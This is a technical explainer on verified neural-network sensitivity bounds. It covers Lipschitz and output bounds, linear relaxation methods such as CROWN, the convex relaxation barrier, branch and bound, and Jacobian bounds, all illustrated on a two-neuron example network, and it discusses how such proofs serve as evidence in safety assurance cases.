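# Verified bounds on neural network sensitivity as evidence for safety assurance

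## What a verified sensitivity bound claims

A verified sensitivity bound is a mathematical proof that a neural network's output, or the rate at which that output changes, stays within stated limits for every input in a stated region. Most such regions contain infinitely many inputs, so no finite set of tests can establish this. Computer scientists took up these proofs because a network that does well on tests may still change its decision when its input changes too slightly for a person to notice. In *When to Trust AI*, Kwiatkowska and Zhang (2023) show a dashboard camera image of a red traffic light that a network classifies as green after a single pixel is turned green. They concede that the example is arguably artificial, but add that some modern cars have misread real traffic signs.

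Anyone who has to approve a network for an aircraft or a medical device would like to rule out such changes. A sensitivity bound rules out some of them, and which ones depends on a few definitions.

### The network and the region

A feed-forward neural network computes its output in layers. Each layer forms weighted sums of the numbers from the previous layer, adds a constant to each sum, and applies a simple nonlinear function to each result. In a ReLU network, that function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A neuron is one weighted sum together with its ReLU. Once training has fixed the weights and constants, the network is an ordinary function f, so we can prove things about it.

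A very small network will serve as the running example. It has two inputs, two neurons and one output:

y = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2)

The two sums come from the first layer in Kwiatkowska and Zhang's worked example, which has further layers after that one. The input region, the set of inputs over which a bound must hold, is the box [−1, 1]², so each input can take any value from −1 to 1.

The exact output range here is [0, 2], which takes only a few lines to derive. If both sums are positive, the output is 2·x1, which is at most 2. If only one sum is positive, the output equals that sum, which is also at most 2. If neither is positive, the output is 0. The inputs (1, 0) and (−1, 0) give 2 and 0, so the output reaches both ends of the range.

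Two neurons, each either on or off, give at most four cases. Sixty neurons, still a tiny network, give up to 2⁶⁰ cases, more than a billion billion. Verification therefore needs software that can avoid checking every case separately.

The bound applies only to inputs inside the region. The small network outputs 6 at (3, 0), but this does not contradict the proven maximum of 2 because that point is outside the box. Singh, Laurel and colleagues (2025), in *Safety and Trust in Artificial Intelligence with Abstract Interpretation*, call a property local when its region is a neighbourhood of one sample input, such as all images that differ slightly from a given photograph, and global when no particular sample defines it. Global properties give stronger guarantees but are hard to write down for images or text, where a single pixel or feature has no clear meaning, so much of the work on such data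 proves local properties. Local bounds around a thousand test images do not cover a new image unless it falls inside one of those neighbourhoods.

### Two kinds of bound

An output bound limits where the output can go. It consists of two numbers l and u such that

l ≤ f(x) ≤ u for every x in the region.

A derivative bound, or Lipschitz bound, limits how fast the output can change. It is a number L such that

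|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖ for every two inputs x and x′ in the region,

where ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between the inputs under some agreed measure (the straight-line distance, say, or the largest change in any one input). The smallest L that works is the local Lipschitz constant: the largest ratio of output change to input change that the region contains. For a smooth function on a convex region, one that contains the straight line between any two of its points, this constant equals the greatest steepness found anywhere in the region. A ReLU network has creases where a neuron switches on or off, and at a crease the slope is undefined. Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks*, proved a version of the result that copes with the creases.

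With both neurons on, the small network's output rises by 2 for each unit increase in x1 and does not depend on x2. With only one neuron on, the output changes by 1 for each unit change in either input. With neither on, it is constant. The local Lipschitz constant is 2 under both of the distance measures just mentioned.

A derivative bound yields an output bound at once. Take a ball of radius ε around an input x0, that is, all inputs within distance ε of it, and put x0 in the place of x′ above. The distance is then at most ε, so the output can differ from f(x0) by at most L·ε:

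f(x0) − Lε ≤ f(x) ≤ f(x0) + Lε.

On a graph, the function must stay inside a double cone with its tip at x0 and sides of slope ±L. The small network's input box is a ball of radius 1 around the origin, if distance means the largest change in any one input. The output at the origin is 0 and L is 2, so the cone gives the output bound [−2, 2]. This bound is valid and its upper limit is exact, but its lower limit is loose because the network never outputs a negative number. An output bound does not limit the slope in return. For example, sin(1000x) stays within [−1, 1], but its slope reaches 1000.

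A classifier picks the class with the highest score, so the useful quantity is the margin between that score and another class's. If the margin is 3 and has a Lipschitz constant of 10, no input change smaller than 0.3 can make the classifier pick that other class instead, provided that the constant is valid out to that distance. The smallest of these distances over all the other classes is a safe radius for the decision.

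### Sound and complete verifiers

A verifier is a program that takes a network, a region and a property, and tries to prove that the property holds throughout the region. In *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025), a verifier can return one of three answers: "true", "false" or "unknown". A verifier is sound if the property holds whenever it returns "true". It is complete if, given enough time, it returns "true" or "false" for every query.

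The small network's output stays below 3 on the box. A verifier that can only establish the bound [0, 4] is sound, because the true range lies inside [0, 4], but it is incomplete, because it has to return "unknown" for this property. Incompleteness wastes time and leaves some true properties unproved. A verifier that reported [0, 1.9] would be unsound, because the output can fall outside that range. It would be worse than useless in a safety argument, because its proofs couldn't be relied on.

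Singh and colleagues point out that checking robustness is NP-complete even for feed-forward ReLU networks, so every known complete method takes exponential time in the worst case. Many tools are therefore sound but incomplete, usually because they replace the network with a simpler function that encloses it.

A certificate is a sensitivity bound together with the computation that proves it. The case-by-case argument for the small network is a simple example, because a reader can check each case without trusting whoever wrote it. But that argument assumes real-number arithmetic, and Szász and colleagues show that a bound sound for the mathematical model may fail for the program that runs on actual hardware.

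### Why an estimate will not do

The terms "sound" and "complete" also apply to testing. As Szász and colleagues observe, a search for counterexamples that returns "true" whenever it finds none is complete by the usual definition. It is not sound, because failing to find a counterexample does not prove that none exists. In the small network, for example, the output reaches its maximum of 2 only along the edge of the box where x1 = 1. A point drawn at random from the box almost surely misses that edge, so the largest output a tester finds will fall a little short of the maximum, however many points they draw. The shortfall soon becomes negligible in this network, but nobody knows how big it is in a large one.

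A more refined approach samples the slopes and extrapolates. The best-known example is the CLEVER score. Weng, Zhang and colleagues proposed it in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018) for image classifiers too large for the verifiers available then. Their procedure draws 500 batches of 1,024 random points around an image, computes the steepness of the margin at each point and keeps the largest value in each batch. It then fits a distribution from extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, to those 500 values. The upper end of the fitted distribution is the estimate of the Lipschitz constant, and dividing the margin by it gives an estimated safe radius.

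A theorem justifies the division, but the number used in it is only an estimate, and experiments by Weng and colleagues show that the resulting radius can be too large. When they measured attacks by straight-line distance on Inception-v3, a large image classifier, between 15% and 25% of the images, depending on the target class, had an estimated safe radius larger than an attack that had already succeeded. For two other large networks the figure was at most 4%, and they add that the overshoot on Inception-v3 was fairly small. That is a reasonable defence of a robustness score, but not of a safety guarantee, because a successful attack inside the "safe" radius refutes the guarantee even if it is only just inside.

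Jordan and Dimakis measured the errors directly, using a method that computes the constant exactly but is slow and limited to small networks. On networks trained to tell handwritten 1s from 7s, the steepest slope among random points was 42% below the true constant. CLEVER's estimate was 37% below, which inflates the safe radius by nearly 60%. On networks trained on synthetic data, CLEVER's estimate was 28% too high. Because CLEVER's error can go in either direction, a user cannot correct for it.

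Proven upper bounds were also inaccurate, but they always erred on the high side. In the same experiment, they exceeded the true constant by 39% to 213% on the digits, and the crudest was almost eleven times the true value on the synthetic data. A bound that is too high makes a network look more sensitive than it is, so it may prevent the manufacturer from proving a true claim, but it won't lead anyone to rely on a false one.

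Goodfellow (2018) objected in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". His supporting example rounds every input to the nearest step of a fine staircase, with 255 steps per unit, before it enters the network. The network behaves almost as before, but the slope of a staircase is zero everywhere except at the jumps, and random points almost never land on a jump. With this staircase in front of the small network, the output still ranges from 0 to 2, but practically every sampled slope is 0, so CLEVER would treat the function as constant. The method assumes a function without jumps, so Goodfellow also replaced the jumps with very steep ramps. Narrower ramps make it less likely that any sample hits one.

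*On Extensions of CLEVER* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) replied the same year. It combined the score with a technique that replaces a non-differentiable input step with a smooth approximation when computing slopes. This fixes the staircase case if the user knows the staircase is there, which Goodfellow had already granted. His remaining objection was that rounding error inside an ordinary network can flatten slopes in the same way, with no warning to the user. A substitution aimed at a known input step does not obviously help with that.

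*An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (Anderson, Gautam and Sojoudi, 2022) surveys randomised smoothing, which gives a statistical guarantee. The guarantee applies to a new classifier, not the original network. The new classifier averages the original network's predictions over random noise added to the input.

### Stable is not the same as right

A network that labels every chest X-ray "healthy" has a Lipschitz constant of zero, because its output never changes. A verifier could instantly certify the best possible sensitivity bound for this network, even though it would miss every sick patient. Singh and colleagues likewise note that a classifier that always predicts the same class is robust but has very low accuracy.

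The problem also arises in less trivial networks. The small network outputs a constant 0 in the quarter of its input box where x1 ≤ −|x2|. The proof that the output doesn't change there would still be valid if the correct output were 1.

Definitions of robustness differ on which label nearby inputs must receive. Kwiatkowska and Zhang require every input near the sample to receive the sample's true label. Szász and colleagues require only the label that the network gives the sample, so a network can meet their definition while confidently misclassifying the sample and its neighbours. Even the stricter definition assumes that the true label stays the same across the whole neighbourhood, which is a judgement about the world that no verifier checks.

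### The place of a proof in an assurance case

Engineers who must justify a safety-critical system often write an assurance case, which Rushby (2017), in *Assurance and Assurance Cases*, describes as a structured argument grounded on evidence. According to the 2011 edition of the international standard 15026-2 (ISO/IEC, 2011), since replaced by a 2022 edition, an assurance case contains a top-level claim about the system, a systematic argument for that claim, and the evidence and explicit assumptions underneath. The top-level claim might be that an infusion pump is acceptably safe for use on a hospital ward. A sensitivity bound can only be evidence for a much narrower claim below it, for instance that sensor noise up to a stated size cannot change the computed dose by more than a stated amount.

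Test results could also support that smaller claim, and a regulator will usually have plenty of them, but they cover only the inputs that somebody tried. A small greyscale image of a handwritten digit has 784 pixels, and trying every combination of just the two extreme values of each pixel would take about 10²³⁶ tests. Where a single bad input can cause harm, a regulator has reason to prefer evidence that covers the whole region.

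A certificate also changes whom the regulator has to trust. Finding a proof may take a very long time, but checking one can be quick. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) proves that, for two common kinds of certificate built from linear inequalities, the checking time grows only in proportion to the size of the inequalities and the certificate. An assessor could in principle check the certificate with independent software instead of relying on the manufacturer's verifier.

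Kwiatkowska and Zhang say that certification takes a lot of computation. They recommend it for safety-critical or security-critical uses, and diagnostic methods that need less computation for other uses.

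## Proving limits on the output by linear relaxation

Interval arithmetic is the simplest way to bound a network's output without listing its cases. It passes a range of values through the layers one at a time. In the small network, x1 and x2 each lie between −1 and 1, so x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 each lie between −2 and 2. ReLU turns each of those ranges into [0, 2], so the sum of the two results lies in [0, 4], which has an upper limit twice the true maximum.

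Interval arithmetic makes this error because it treats the two neurons as independent. The first neuron outputs 2 only at (1, 1) and the second only at (1, −1), so they can never both output 2 for the same input. A better bound has to account for the inputs they share. Linear relaxation does this by enclosing each ReLU between two straight lines and writing those lines as formulas in the inputs, so that terms from different neurons can cancel.

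### Two lines around each neuron

Let z be the input of a neuron, that is, the weighted sum before the ReLU, and suppose we already know that l ≤ z ≤ u throughout the region. There are three cases:

- If l ≥ 0, the neuron is always on and ReLU(z) = z.
- If u ≤ 0, the neuron is always off and ReLU(z) = 0.
- If l < 0 < u, the neuron is unstable, and we enclose it between two lines: αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), where α is any number from 0 to 1.

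The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph over the range, at (l, 0) and (u, u). The graph bends upwards, so it stays below this line. The lower line passes through the origin and never rises above the graph as long as its slope is between 0 and 1.

The first two cases are exact, so all the error comes from unstable neurons. Both neurons of the small network are unstable, with l = −2 and u = 2, which makes the upper line z/2 + 1. At z = 0, that line is 1 unit above the ReLU. With the narrower range [−0.2, 0.2], the gap would be only 0.1, which is why verifiers use so much computation to narrow the ranges.

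### Carrying the lines back to the input

Suppose we have an upper bound on the output of the form a·h + c, where h lists the outputs of a ReLU layer, a holds one coefficient for each neuron, and c is a constant. To move this bound back past the layer, we replace each neuron's output by one of its two lines. Where the coefficient is positive, a larger neuron output means a larger total, so we need the upper line. Where it is negative, we need the lower line. If a⁺ keeps the positive entries of a and a⁻ the negative ones, with zeros elsewhere, then

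a·h + c ≤ a⁺·(upper lines) + a⁻·(lower lines) + c.

The right-hand side is linear in the neuron inputs z, and z = Wh′ + b, where h′ is the list of outputs from the previous layer, W is the table of weights and b is the list of constants. Substituting Wh′ + b for z gives a bound of the original form, one layer closer to the input. Repeating this step until the bound is in terms of the network's input is called backward substitution. For a lower bound, the two lines swap roles.

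In the small network both coefficients are 1, so we take the upper line twice:

y ≤ (x1 + x2)/2 + 1 + (x1 − x2)/2 + 1 = x1 + 2.

The x2 terms cancel, which could not happen in interval arithmetic. If the output were ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1 − x2) instead, the second ReLU would have a negative coefficient, so we would use its lower line. With α = 0, this gives an upper bound of (x1 + x2)/2 + 1, which is at most 2, the true maximum of that network.

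The last step, concretisation, turns the formula into a number. On a box with centre x0 and half-width ε, a linear function a·x + c is largest when every input sits at whichever end of its range suits the sign of its coefficient. Each input then adds ε times the size of its coefficient, so the maximum is

a·x0 + ε‖a‖₁ + c,

where ‖a‖₁ is the sum of the coefficients' absolute values. Mathematicians call this the dual norm of the largest-change distance that defines the box. Balls under other distances have dual norms of their own and equally short formulas. For x1 + 2 on the box [−1, 1]², the centre contributes 0, the norm contributes 1 and the constant 2, so y ≤ 3.

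That improves on 4, but it does not quite prove the property from the previous section, that the output stays below 3.

In a deeper network, the ranges [l, u] of the later neurons are not known in advance. The usual way to find them is to treat each hidden neuron as the output of a shorter network and run the same procedure on it, layer by layer. This step takes most of the computation. In *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) report that the method takes on the order of m²n³ operations for m layers of n neurons, and that it computed bounds for networks of more than 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core.

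### Choosing the lower line

Every α from 0 to 1 gives a sound bound, but some bounds are much tighter than others. For the small network, α = 0 in both neurons gives y ≥ 0, which is exact. With α = 1, the bound is y ≥ (x1 + x2) + (x1 − x2) = 2·x1, whose minimum on the box is −2. Setting α to the slope of the upper line, here 1/2, gives y ≥ x1 ≥ −1.

Much of the early work differs mainly in how it chooses α, the slope of the lower line. Wong and Kolter, in *Provable defenses against adversarial examples via the convex outer adversarial polytope* (2017), enclosed all reachable outputs in a convex set and bounded it through the dual of a linear program, a companion problem in which any feasible solution gives a valid bound. Their method and Fast-Lin (2018) gave the lower line the same slope as the upper one. CROWN, by Zhang and colleagues, sets α = 1 when u is at least as large as |l| and α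 = 0 otherwise, which minimises the area between the lower line and the ReLU. On a network with seven layers of 1,024 neurons, trained on the small colour photographs in CIFAR-10, this rule gave a certified radius 26% larger than Fast-Lin's.

However, area is only a rule of thumb for choosing α. In the small network, u equals |l|, so CROWN's rule sets α = 1 and gives −2, the worst of the three lower bounds.

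DeepPoly, which Gagandeep Singh and three co-authors published in 2019, uses the same relaxation. Baader, Müller and colleagues call the two methods mathematically identical in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (2023). That is true for ReLU networks, but for smooth functions such as tanh the methods use different linear bounds, and neither method's bounds are always tighter.

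α-CROWN, from 2021, stops guessing. It treats the slopes as adjustable parameters and improves them by gradient steps, much as one trains a network. Since every setting is sound, the search can stop at any time and still leave a valid proof. The gain can be large. In experiments by Shi, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities*, plain CROWN verified 18 of 100 handwritten digits on one tanh network, and optimising the lines raised this to 65.

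These methods originally needed a separate derivation for each kind of network. *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (Xu, Shi and Zhang, 2020) automated the derivation. Its open-source library, auto_LiRPA, works out the backward substitution for any network written as a graph of elementary operations, much as machine-learning software works out derivatives. It was the first tool of this kind to handle architectures such as DenseNet and the Transformer, and later verifiers build on it.

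### The convex relaxation barrier

α-CROWN does nothing for the small network's upper bound, because α appears only in the lower line. One might hope to do better by keeping several lines per neuron. The tightest convex enclosure of a single unstable ReLU is a triangle, bounded below by both 0 and z and above by the line u(z − l)/(u − l). If every neuron has its triangle, finding the largest output is a linear program, a problem that standard software solves exactly.

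For the small network, the linear program also returns 3. At the input (1, 0), both neuron inputs are 1 and the true output is 2, but each triangle allows a neuron output of up to 1.5, so the total can reach 3. Tighter ranges cannot lower this bound, because [−2, 2] is already the exact range of both neuron inputs.

In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) put CROWN, DeepPoly, Fast-Lin and the Wong–Kolter method into one framework and proved that none can give tighter bounds than the linear program with the best enclosure for each neuron. Under mild conditions the dual problem has the same optimum, so solving it instead does not tighten the bounds.

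They then measured how much the limit matters, using a cluster of 1,000 machines and more than 22 years of processor time. One of their networks had two hidden layers of 100 neurons and had been trained on handwritten digits with attacked images mixed in. They estimated the share of test images that the network would misclassify under some change of at most 0.1 per pixel. An attack succeeded on 16% of the images, and an exact solver with a one-hour time limit proved that the share was at most 34%. The fast Wong–Kolter method gave an upper bound of 71%, and the best linear program gave 62%. The optimal relaxation therefore improved on the fast one by about ten percentage points, but its bound was still at least 27 points too high.

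The linear program came much closer to the true share for a network trained with the Wong–Kolter bound as part of its objective. At the same pixel change, the true share was 14.5% and the linear program proved an upper bound of 17.2%. The barrier therefore matters most for networks that were not trained with verification in mind, which include most of the networks a manufacturer already has.

A looser relaxation can be better for training than the tightest one. In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) trained the same digit network with several relaxations and certified each resulting network for changes of up to 0.3 per pixel. Training with plain intervals let them certify 86.8% of images, compared with 70.2% for CROWN. They attribute the difference to CROWN being harder to optimise, since its bound jumps when a neuron's lower line switches slope,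 and a small training step can then have an unexpected effect. However, Baader and colleagues note that interval training severely reduces accuracy on ordinary inputs.

### Relaxing neurons together

The barrier applies to methods that enclose each neuron separately, given only the range of its input. In the small network, that range hides a useful fact. As x1 and x2 move over the box, the pair of neuron inputs (z1, z2) does not fill the square [−2, 2]². It fills only the diamond |z1| + |z2| ≤ 2. Let h1 and h2 be the two neuron outputs. At the corners of the diamond, the sum h1 + h2 equals (z1 + z2)/2 + 1, and since the sum bends upwards it cannot exceed that expression anywhere inside. Hence

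h1 + h2 ≤ (z1 + z2)/2 + 1 = x1 + 1 ≤ 2.

This single inequality, which involves both neurons, closes the whole gap. Multi-neuron relaxations enclose small groups of neurons jointly to find such inequalities. Cutting-plane methods add them one by one to an existing relaxation, choosing those that remove impossible combinations of neuron values without removing any possible ones.

Shi and colleagues collected figures for a network with sigmoid functions on which DeepPoly verified 30 of 100 digits and the multi-neuron method PRIMA verified 53. Optimising the lines without joint constraints verified 62, so adding joint constraints isn't always the best use of computing time.

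A method can also get past the barrier while still handling one neuron at a time. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) relaxes a neuron as a function of all its separate inputs instead of their weighted sum. In the small network, the tightest such relaxation bounds ReLU(x1 + x2) by both x1 + 1 and x2 + 1, whereas the triangle bounds it only by their average. It also bounds ReLU(x1 − x2) by both x1 + 1 and 1 − x2. Adding x2 + 1 and 1 − x2 gives y ≤ 2. In experiments on standard benchmark networks, a fast algorithm based on this idea did better than any method subject to the barrier could.

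Baader and colleagues asked whether rewriting the network could avoid the problem. Many ReLU networks can compute the same function, and a relaxation might be exact on some of them. For piecewise linear functions of one variable, they found that multi-neuron relaxations are exact on a suitable single-layer network. For two variables, they proved that no finite ReLU network that computes max(x1, x2) has exact triangle-relaxation bounds on every box. This is striking because the function's maximum on a box is simply its value at the corner where both inputs are largest.

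Their result for several variables covers only single-neuron relaxations and does not establish how precise joint relaxations can be. A joint relaxation of the entire network would be exact, but computing it is no easier than the original verification problem.

### Why exact answers are expensive

The original problem is NP-hard, which means that a fast general method for solving it would also give fast methods for thousands of other problems for which none is known. Zhang and colleagues credit the proof for ReLU networks to the 2017 paper that introduced Reluplex, an early exact verifier.

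The best-known hard problem of this kind is deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a logical formula made of clauses such as "a or b or not c", all of which must hold. Any such formula can be turned into a network with one input between 0 and 1 for each variable, where 1 stands for true. The clause above becomes a neuron ReLU(1 − a − b − (1 − c)), which outputs 1 if all three parts are false and 0 if at least one is true. Each variable also gets a term like a − ReLU(2a − 1), which is 0 when a is 0 or 1 and positive in between. (The input a counts as a neuron too, because ReLU(a) = a here.) The network's output is the sum of all these terms, which is never negative and reaches 0 exactly when the formula has a solution. A verifier that could always quickly decide whether the output stays above 0 on the box could therefore quickly decide whether any such formula has a solution.

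The on-or-off choices make the problem hard in the worst case. Practical networks can be easier, but exact methods can be slow even on small ones. According to Zhang and colleagues, Reluplex can take several hours to find the smallest harmful change to one input of a network with 300 neurons. Salman and colleagues ran an exact solver that encodes each neuron's choice as a whole-number variable. It finished within its one-hour limit on networks trained for verification, but on one normally trained network with 200 hidden neurons, it could only narrow the share of vulnerable images to between 20% and 49%.

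### Branch and bound

Branch and bound combines the fast bounds with exact case analysis. It first tries to prove the property by relaxation. If that fails, it picks an unstable neuron and splits the problem into two subproblems, one where the neuron's input is at least 0 and one where it is at most 0. In each, the neuron is stable and its relaxation error disappears. The procedure bounds both subproblems, discards those it can prove, and splits the rest again. It returns "true" when no subproblems remain, "false" when it finds a counterexample, or "unknown" when time runs out.

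In the small network, we split on the first neuron. When it is off, the output is at most (x1 − x2)/2 + 1, which is at most 2. When it is on, the bound is x1 + x2 + (x1 − x2)/2 + 1, which still reaches 3 at (1, 1), so we split that half on the second neuron. This gives two of the cases from the previous section, and the output is at most 2 in both. The three subproblems together give the exact maximum of 2.

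The lower bound needs one more idea. Where both neurons are on, the output is 2·x1, but concretising this over the whole box gives −2, because the formula no longer shows that we restricted the inputs. β-CROWN, also from 2021, puts the restriction back into the bound. Within this subproblem x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 are both at least 0, so subtracting any non-negative multiples β1 and β2 of them can only lower the expression:

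2·x1 ≥ 2·x1 − β1(x1 + x2) − β2(x1 − x2).

With β1 = β2 = 1, the right-hand side is 0, which is the true minimum. β-CROWN finds good multipliers with the same gradient steps that tune α, so it needs no separate linear-program solver. A graphics processor can work on many subproblems at once.

A ReLU network has finitely many neurons, so branch and bound must finish if it solves the fully split subproblems exactly. However, k unstable neurons can produce up to 2ᵏ subproblems, and a wider input region makes more neurons unstable while loosening the bounds on each. Good verifiers are designed to discard most branches near the top of the tree, but they are not guaranteed to do so.

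An alternative is to split the input region and relax each part separately. *Tightened Convex Relaxations for Neural Network Robustness Certification* (Anderson, Ma and colleagues, 2020) proves that, for networks with one layer, splitting never makes the linear-program bound worse, and that a well-chosen finite division removes the error completely. The choice of division matters even in two dimensions. Cutting the small network's box into left and right halves lowers the upper bound from 3 to 8/3, which is enough to prove that the output stays below 3. Cutting it into four equal squares lowers the bound to 2.5, and cutting it into four triangles along the diagonals, where the neurons switch, lowers it to exactly 2.

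Splitting the input works well when there are only a few inputs, such as the sensor readings of a controller. Images have hundreds or thousands of inputs, and halving one pixel's range changes very little, so Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification*, split on neurons for larger inputs. They also use the bounds differently, to estimate what proportion of a region satisfies a property, which is still informative when the property fails somewhere in the region.

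### Functions other than ReLU

Many networks use smooth functions such as tanh or the sigmoid, and Transformers also multiply and divide. Linear relaxation can handle all of these if one can find lines that bound the function from above and below over its input range. For tanh, which curves upwards left of zero and downwards right of it, Zhang and colleagues use tangents and chords. On a range to the right of zero, a tangent lies above the curve and the chord between the end points lies below it. On a range that includes zero, each line passes through one end point and is tangent to the curve on the other side of zero.

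Branching is harder to extend beyond ReLU. Splitting a ReLU at 0 removes its relaxation error because the function is straight on both sides, but a sine wave has no natural split point, and splitting only reduces its error. GenBaB, the method of Shi and colleagues, chooses the split point that minimises the total area between the upper and lower lines on the two sides. It calculates these points once per network and stores them in a table, which took 49 to 761 seconds in their tests. To choose which neuron to split, it estimates how much each possible split would improve the final bound, using linear formulas saved from the first pass.

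The tests used CIFAR-10 images with changes of up to 1/255 per pixel, excluding every image that plain CROWN could already verify or an attack could break. On a network with sine functions, branching raised the number of images verified from 4 to 60 out of 100. Most of that gain came from a better choice of which neuron to branch on, which raised the number from 9 with basic branching to 56. The stored split points added the last 4.

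On four small vision Transformers, branching raised the number of verified images from between 1 and 11 to between 49 and 72. Most of this gain came from the older technique of splitting ReLUs, which verified between 47 and 70 images on its own. For LSTMs, a kind of network for sequences, the improvement was at most five images.

The most practical test involved a network that plans the output of electric power plants. The properties were physical constraints on the plan, such as balance between generation and demand, and the calculation to verify included the sine and square functions in those constraints. GenBaB proved 22 of 23 queries, and an attack had already found a counterexample to the other. Without branching, the verifier proved 16.

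### Keeping the shape of the region

All these methods give each input to a layer's neurons its own range, which puts a box around the set of values that can occur. The box fits poorly if the input region is a ball under Euclidean distance, because in n dimensions the box's corners are √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface, or 28 times for a 784-pixel digit image. The lines that bound each neuron must then hold for many combinations of values that never occur.

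Semidefinite programming, a more powerful but slower kind of optimisation, can handle the ball directly. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (Chiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that such methods remain impractical beyond about 10,000 neurons. SDP-CROWN (2025) brought part of their precision into backward substitution by enclosing the neuron inputs in both a box and an ellipsoid aligned with the coordinate axes. But multiplying by a weight matrix usually turns a ball into a slanted ellipsoid. If that ellipsoid is long and thin, an axis-aligned one must be much larger to enclose it.

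The 2026 method keeps the slanted shape by representing the neuron inputs as the image of the previous layer's region under the weights, much as the diamond in the small network is the image of the input box. It also adjusts the slopes of the lines to fit this shape, whereas SDP-CROWN reused the slopes from α-CROWN. Enforcing the resulting matrix condition exactly would be too slow, so the method uses a stricter condition that is faster to check. The bound remains sound but is slightly less precise.

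Chiu and colleagues measured verified accuracy, the share of test images for which the verifier proves a correct classification throughout the region. They included five networks that had not been trained to have small Lipschitz constants.

| Network | Radius | Best earlier method | Affine-image method | With branch and bound | Ceiling set by attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, normal training | 0.15 | 42% | 69% | 86.5% | 98% |
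| Digits, trained against attacks | 0.25 | 33% | 90.5% | 96.5% | 98.5% |
| CIFAR-10, normal training | 8/255 | 34.5% | 51.5% | 61.5% | 75.5% |
| CIFAR-10, trained against attacks (CNN-A-Adv) | 32/255 | 13.5% | 39.5% | 49% | 63.5% |
| CIFAR-10, trained against attacks (CNN-A-Adv4) | 32/255 | 14.5% | 37.5% | 42% | 53% |

The gains over the best earlier method were 17 to 57.5 percentage points, or 27 to 63.5 with branch and bound. On networks trained to have small Lipschitz constants, where SDP-CROWN already did well, the gains without branch and bound were only 2 to 11.5 points.

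These gains are large, but they were reported by the method's own developers, for small image classifiers and for balls rather than boxes. Two of the competing methods, β-CROWN and a cutting-plane method called BICCOS, were developed from work on boxes, where Chiu and colleagues describe ordinary bound propagation as highly effective. The new method's mathematics extends to boxes, but the reported comparison does not show that it would help as much there. On the three CIFAR-10 networks, the proven share of images is still 11 to 14.5 points below the ceiling. For the images in that gap, the attack found no counterexample and the verifier found no proof within its 150-second limit.

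## Proving limits on the rate of change

Proving a limit on how steeply a network's output changes requires a bound on the network's derivatives, because even a tight bound on the output allows steep changes within that range. Verifiers bound the derivatives by relaxing the Jacobian, the table of partial derivatives of every output with respect to every input. For a network with one output, the Jacobian is a single row with one partial derivative per input.

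### Weights and switches

The slope of a ReLU is 1 when the neuron is on and 0 when it is off, so each neuron acts on the derivative as a switch. By the chain rule, the Jacobian of a network with n layers is

J = Wₙ · Δₙ₋₁ · Wₙ₋₁ · … · Δ₁ · W₁,

where the Ws are the tables of weights and each Δ has one layer's switches on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Training has fixed the weights, so only the switches depend on the input. If s1 and s2 are the switches of the small network's two neurons, its Jacobian is

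J = (s1 + s2, s1 − s2).

In 1975 the mathematician Frank Clarke proposed a substitute for the missing slope at a crease. It consists of the limits of the slopes at nearby points where they exist, along with every value between those limits. For a ReLU at 0, this gives the interval [0, 1]. The Clarke Jacobian extends the idea to functions with several inputs and outputs. For example, at the point (0.5, −0.5), the small network's first neuron is at its crease and its second is on. The Jacobian is (2, 0) on one side of the crease and (1, −1) on the other, so the Clarke Jacobian contains both rows and all weighted averages of them. On a convex region, the local Lipschitz constant is the largest norm of any matrix in the Clarke Jacobians at the region's points.

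A verifier treats the switch of every unstable neuron as an unknown number between 0 and 1. Allowing intermediate values doesn't increase the maximum norm of the Jacobian, because the Jacobian is linear in each switch when the others are fixed, so its norm is largest when that switch is 0 or 1. The method is sound but loses precision because it allows combinations of 0s and 1s that no input produces. For example, ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) is always 0, but a verifier that gives each neuron its own switch allows any slope from −1 to 1.

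### Three bounds for the small network

When distance means the largest change in any one input (the ℓ∞ distance), the norm to bound is the sum of the absolute partial derivatives. If every input changes by at most t, the output changes by at most t times the bound on this sum. With several outputs, the norm is the largest of these sums across the outputs.

The crudest method multiplies the norms of the layers. In the small network, the absolute values in each row of the first weight table sum to 2, as do those in the single row of the second, so each layer has norm 2. A ReLU never increases the difference between two inputs, so the network's Lipschitz constant is at most 2 × 2 = 4. This bound holds for all inputs because the calculation doesn't depend on the region.

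Bounding the Jacobian entry by entry gives a better result. Both neurons are unstable on the box, so s1 + s2 lies in [0, 2] and s1 − s2 lies in [−1, 1]. The largest absolute values are 2 and 1, which add up to 3. But the first entry reaches 2 only when both neurons are on, and the second reaches 1 or −1 only when exactly one of them is. If we keep the entries together, the norm is

|s1 + s2| + |s1 − s2| = 2 · max(s1, s2) ≤ 2,

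which is the exact constant.

Such exact calculations soon become impractical. *RecurJac* (Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh, 2018) cites a proof that finding the largest possible sum is NP-complete even for networks with one hidden layer. This problem is equivalent to the well-known graph problem of dividing the nodes into two groups so that as many edges as possible run between them.

The bounds on individual entries can also show whether y rises or falls with an input. The derivative in x1 lies in [0, 2], which proves that y never falls as x1 rises anywhere in the box. An output bound cannot prove this. The derivative in x2 lies in [−1, 1], so the bound allows y to rise or fall as x2 rises. It does both, since y = |x2| when x1 is 0.

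### A switch times a derivative of unknown sign

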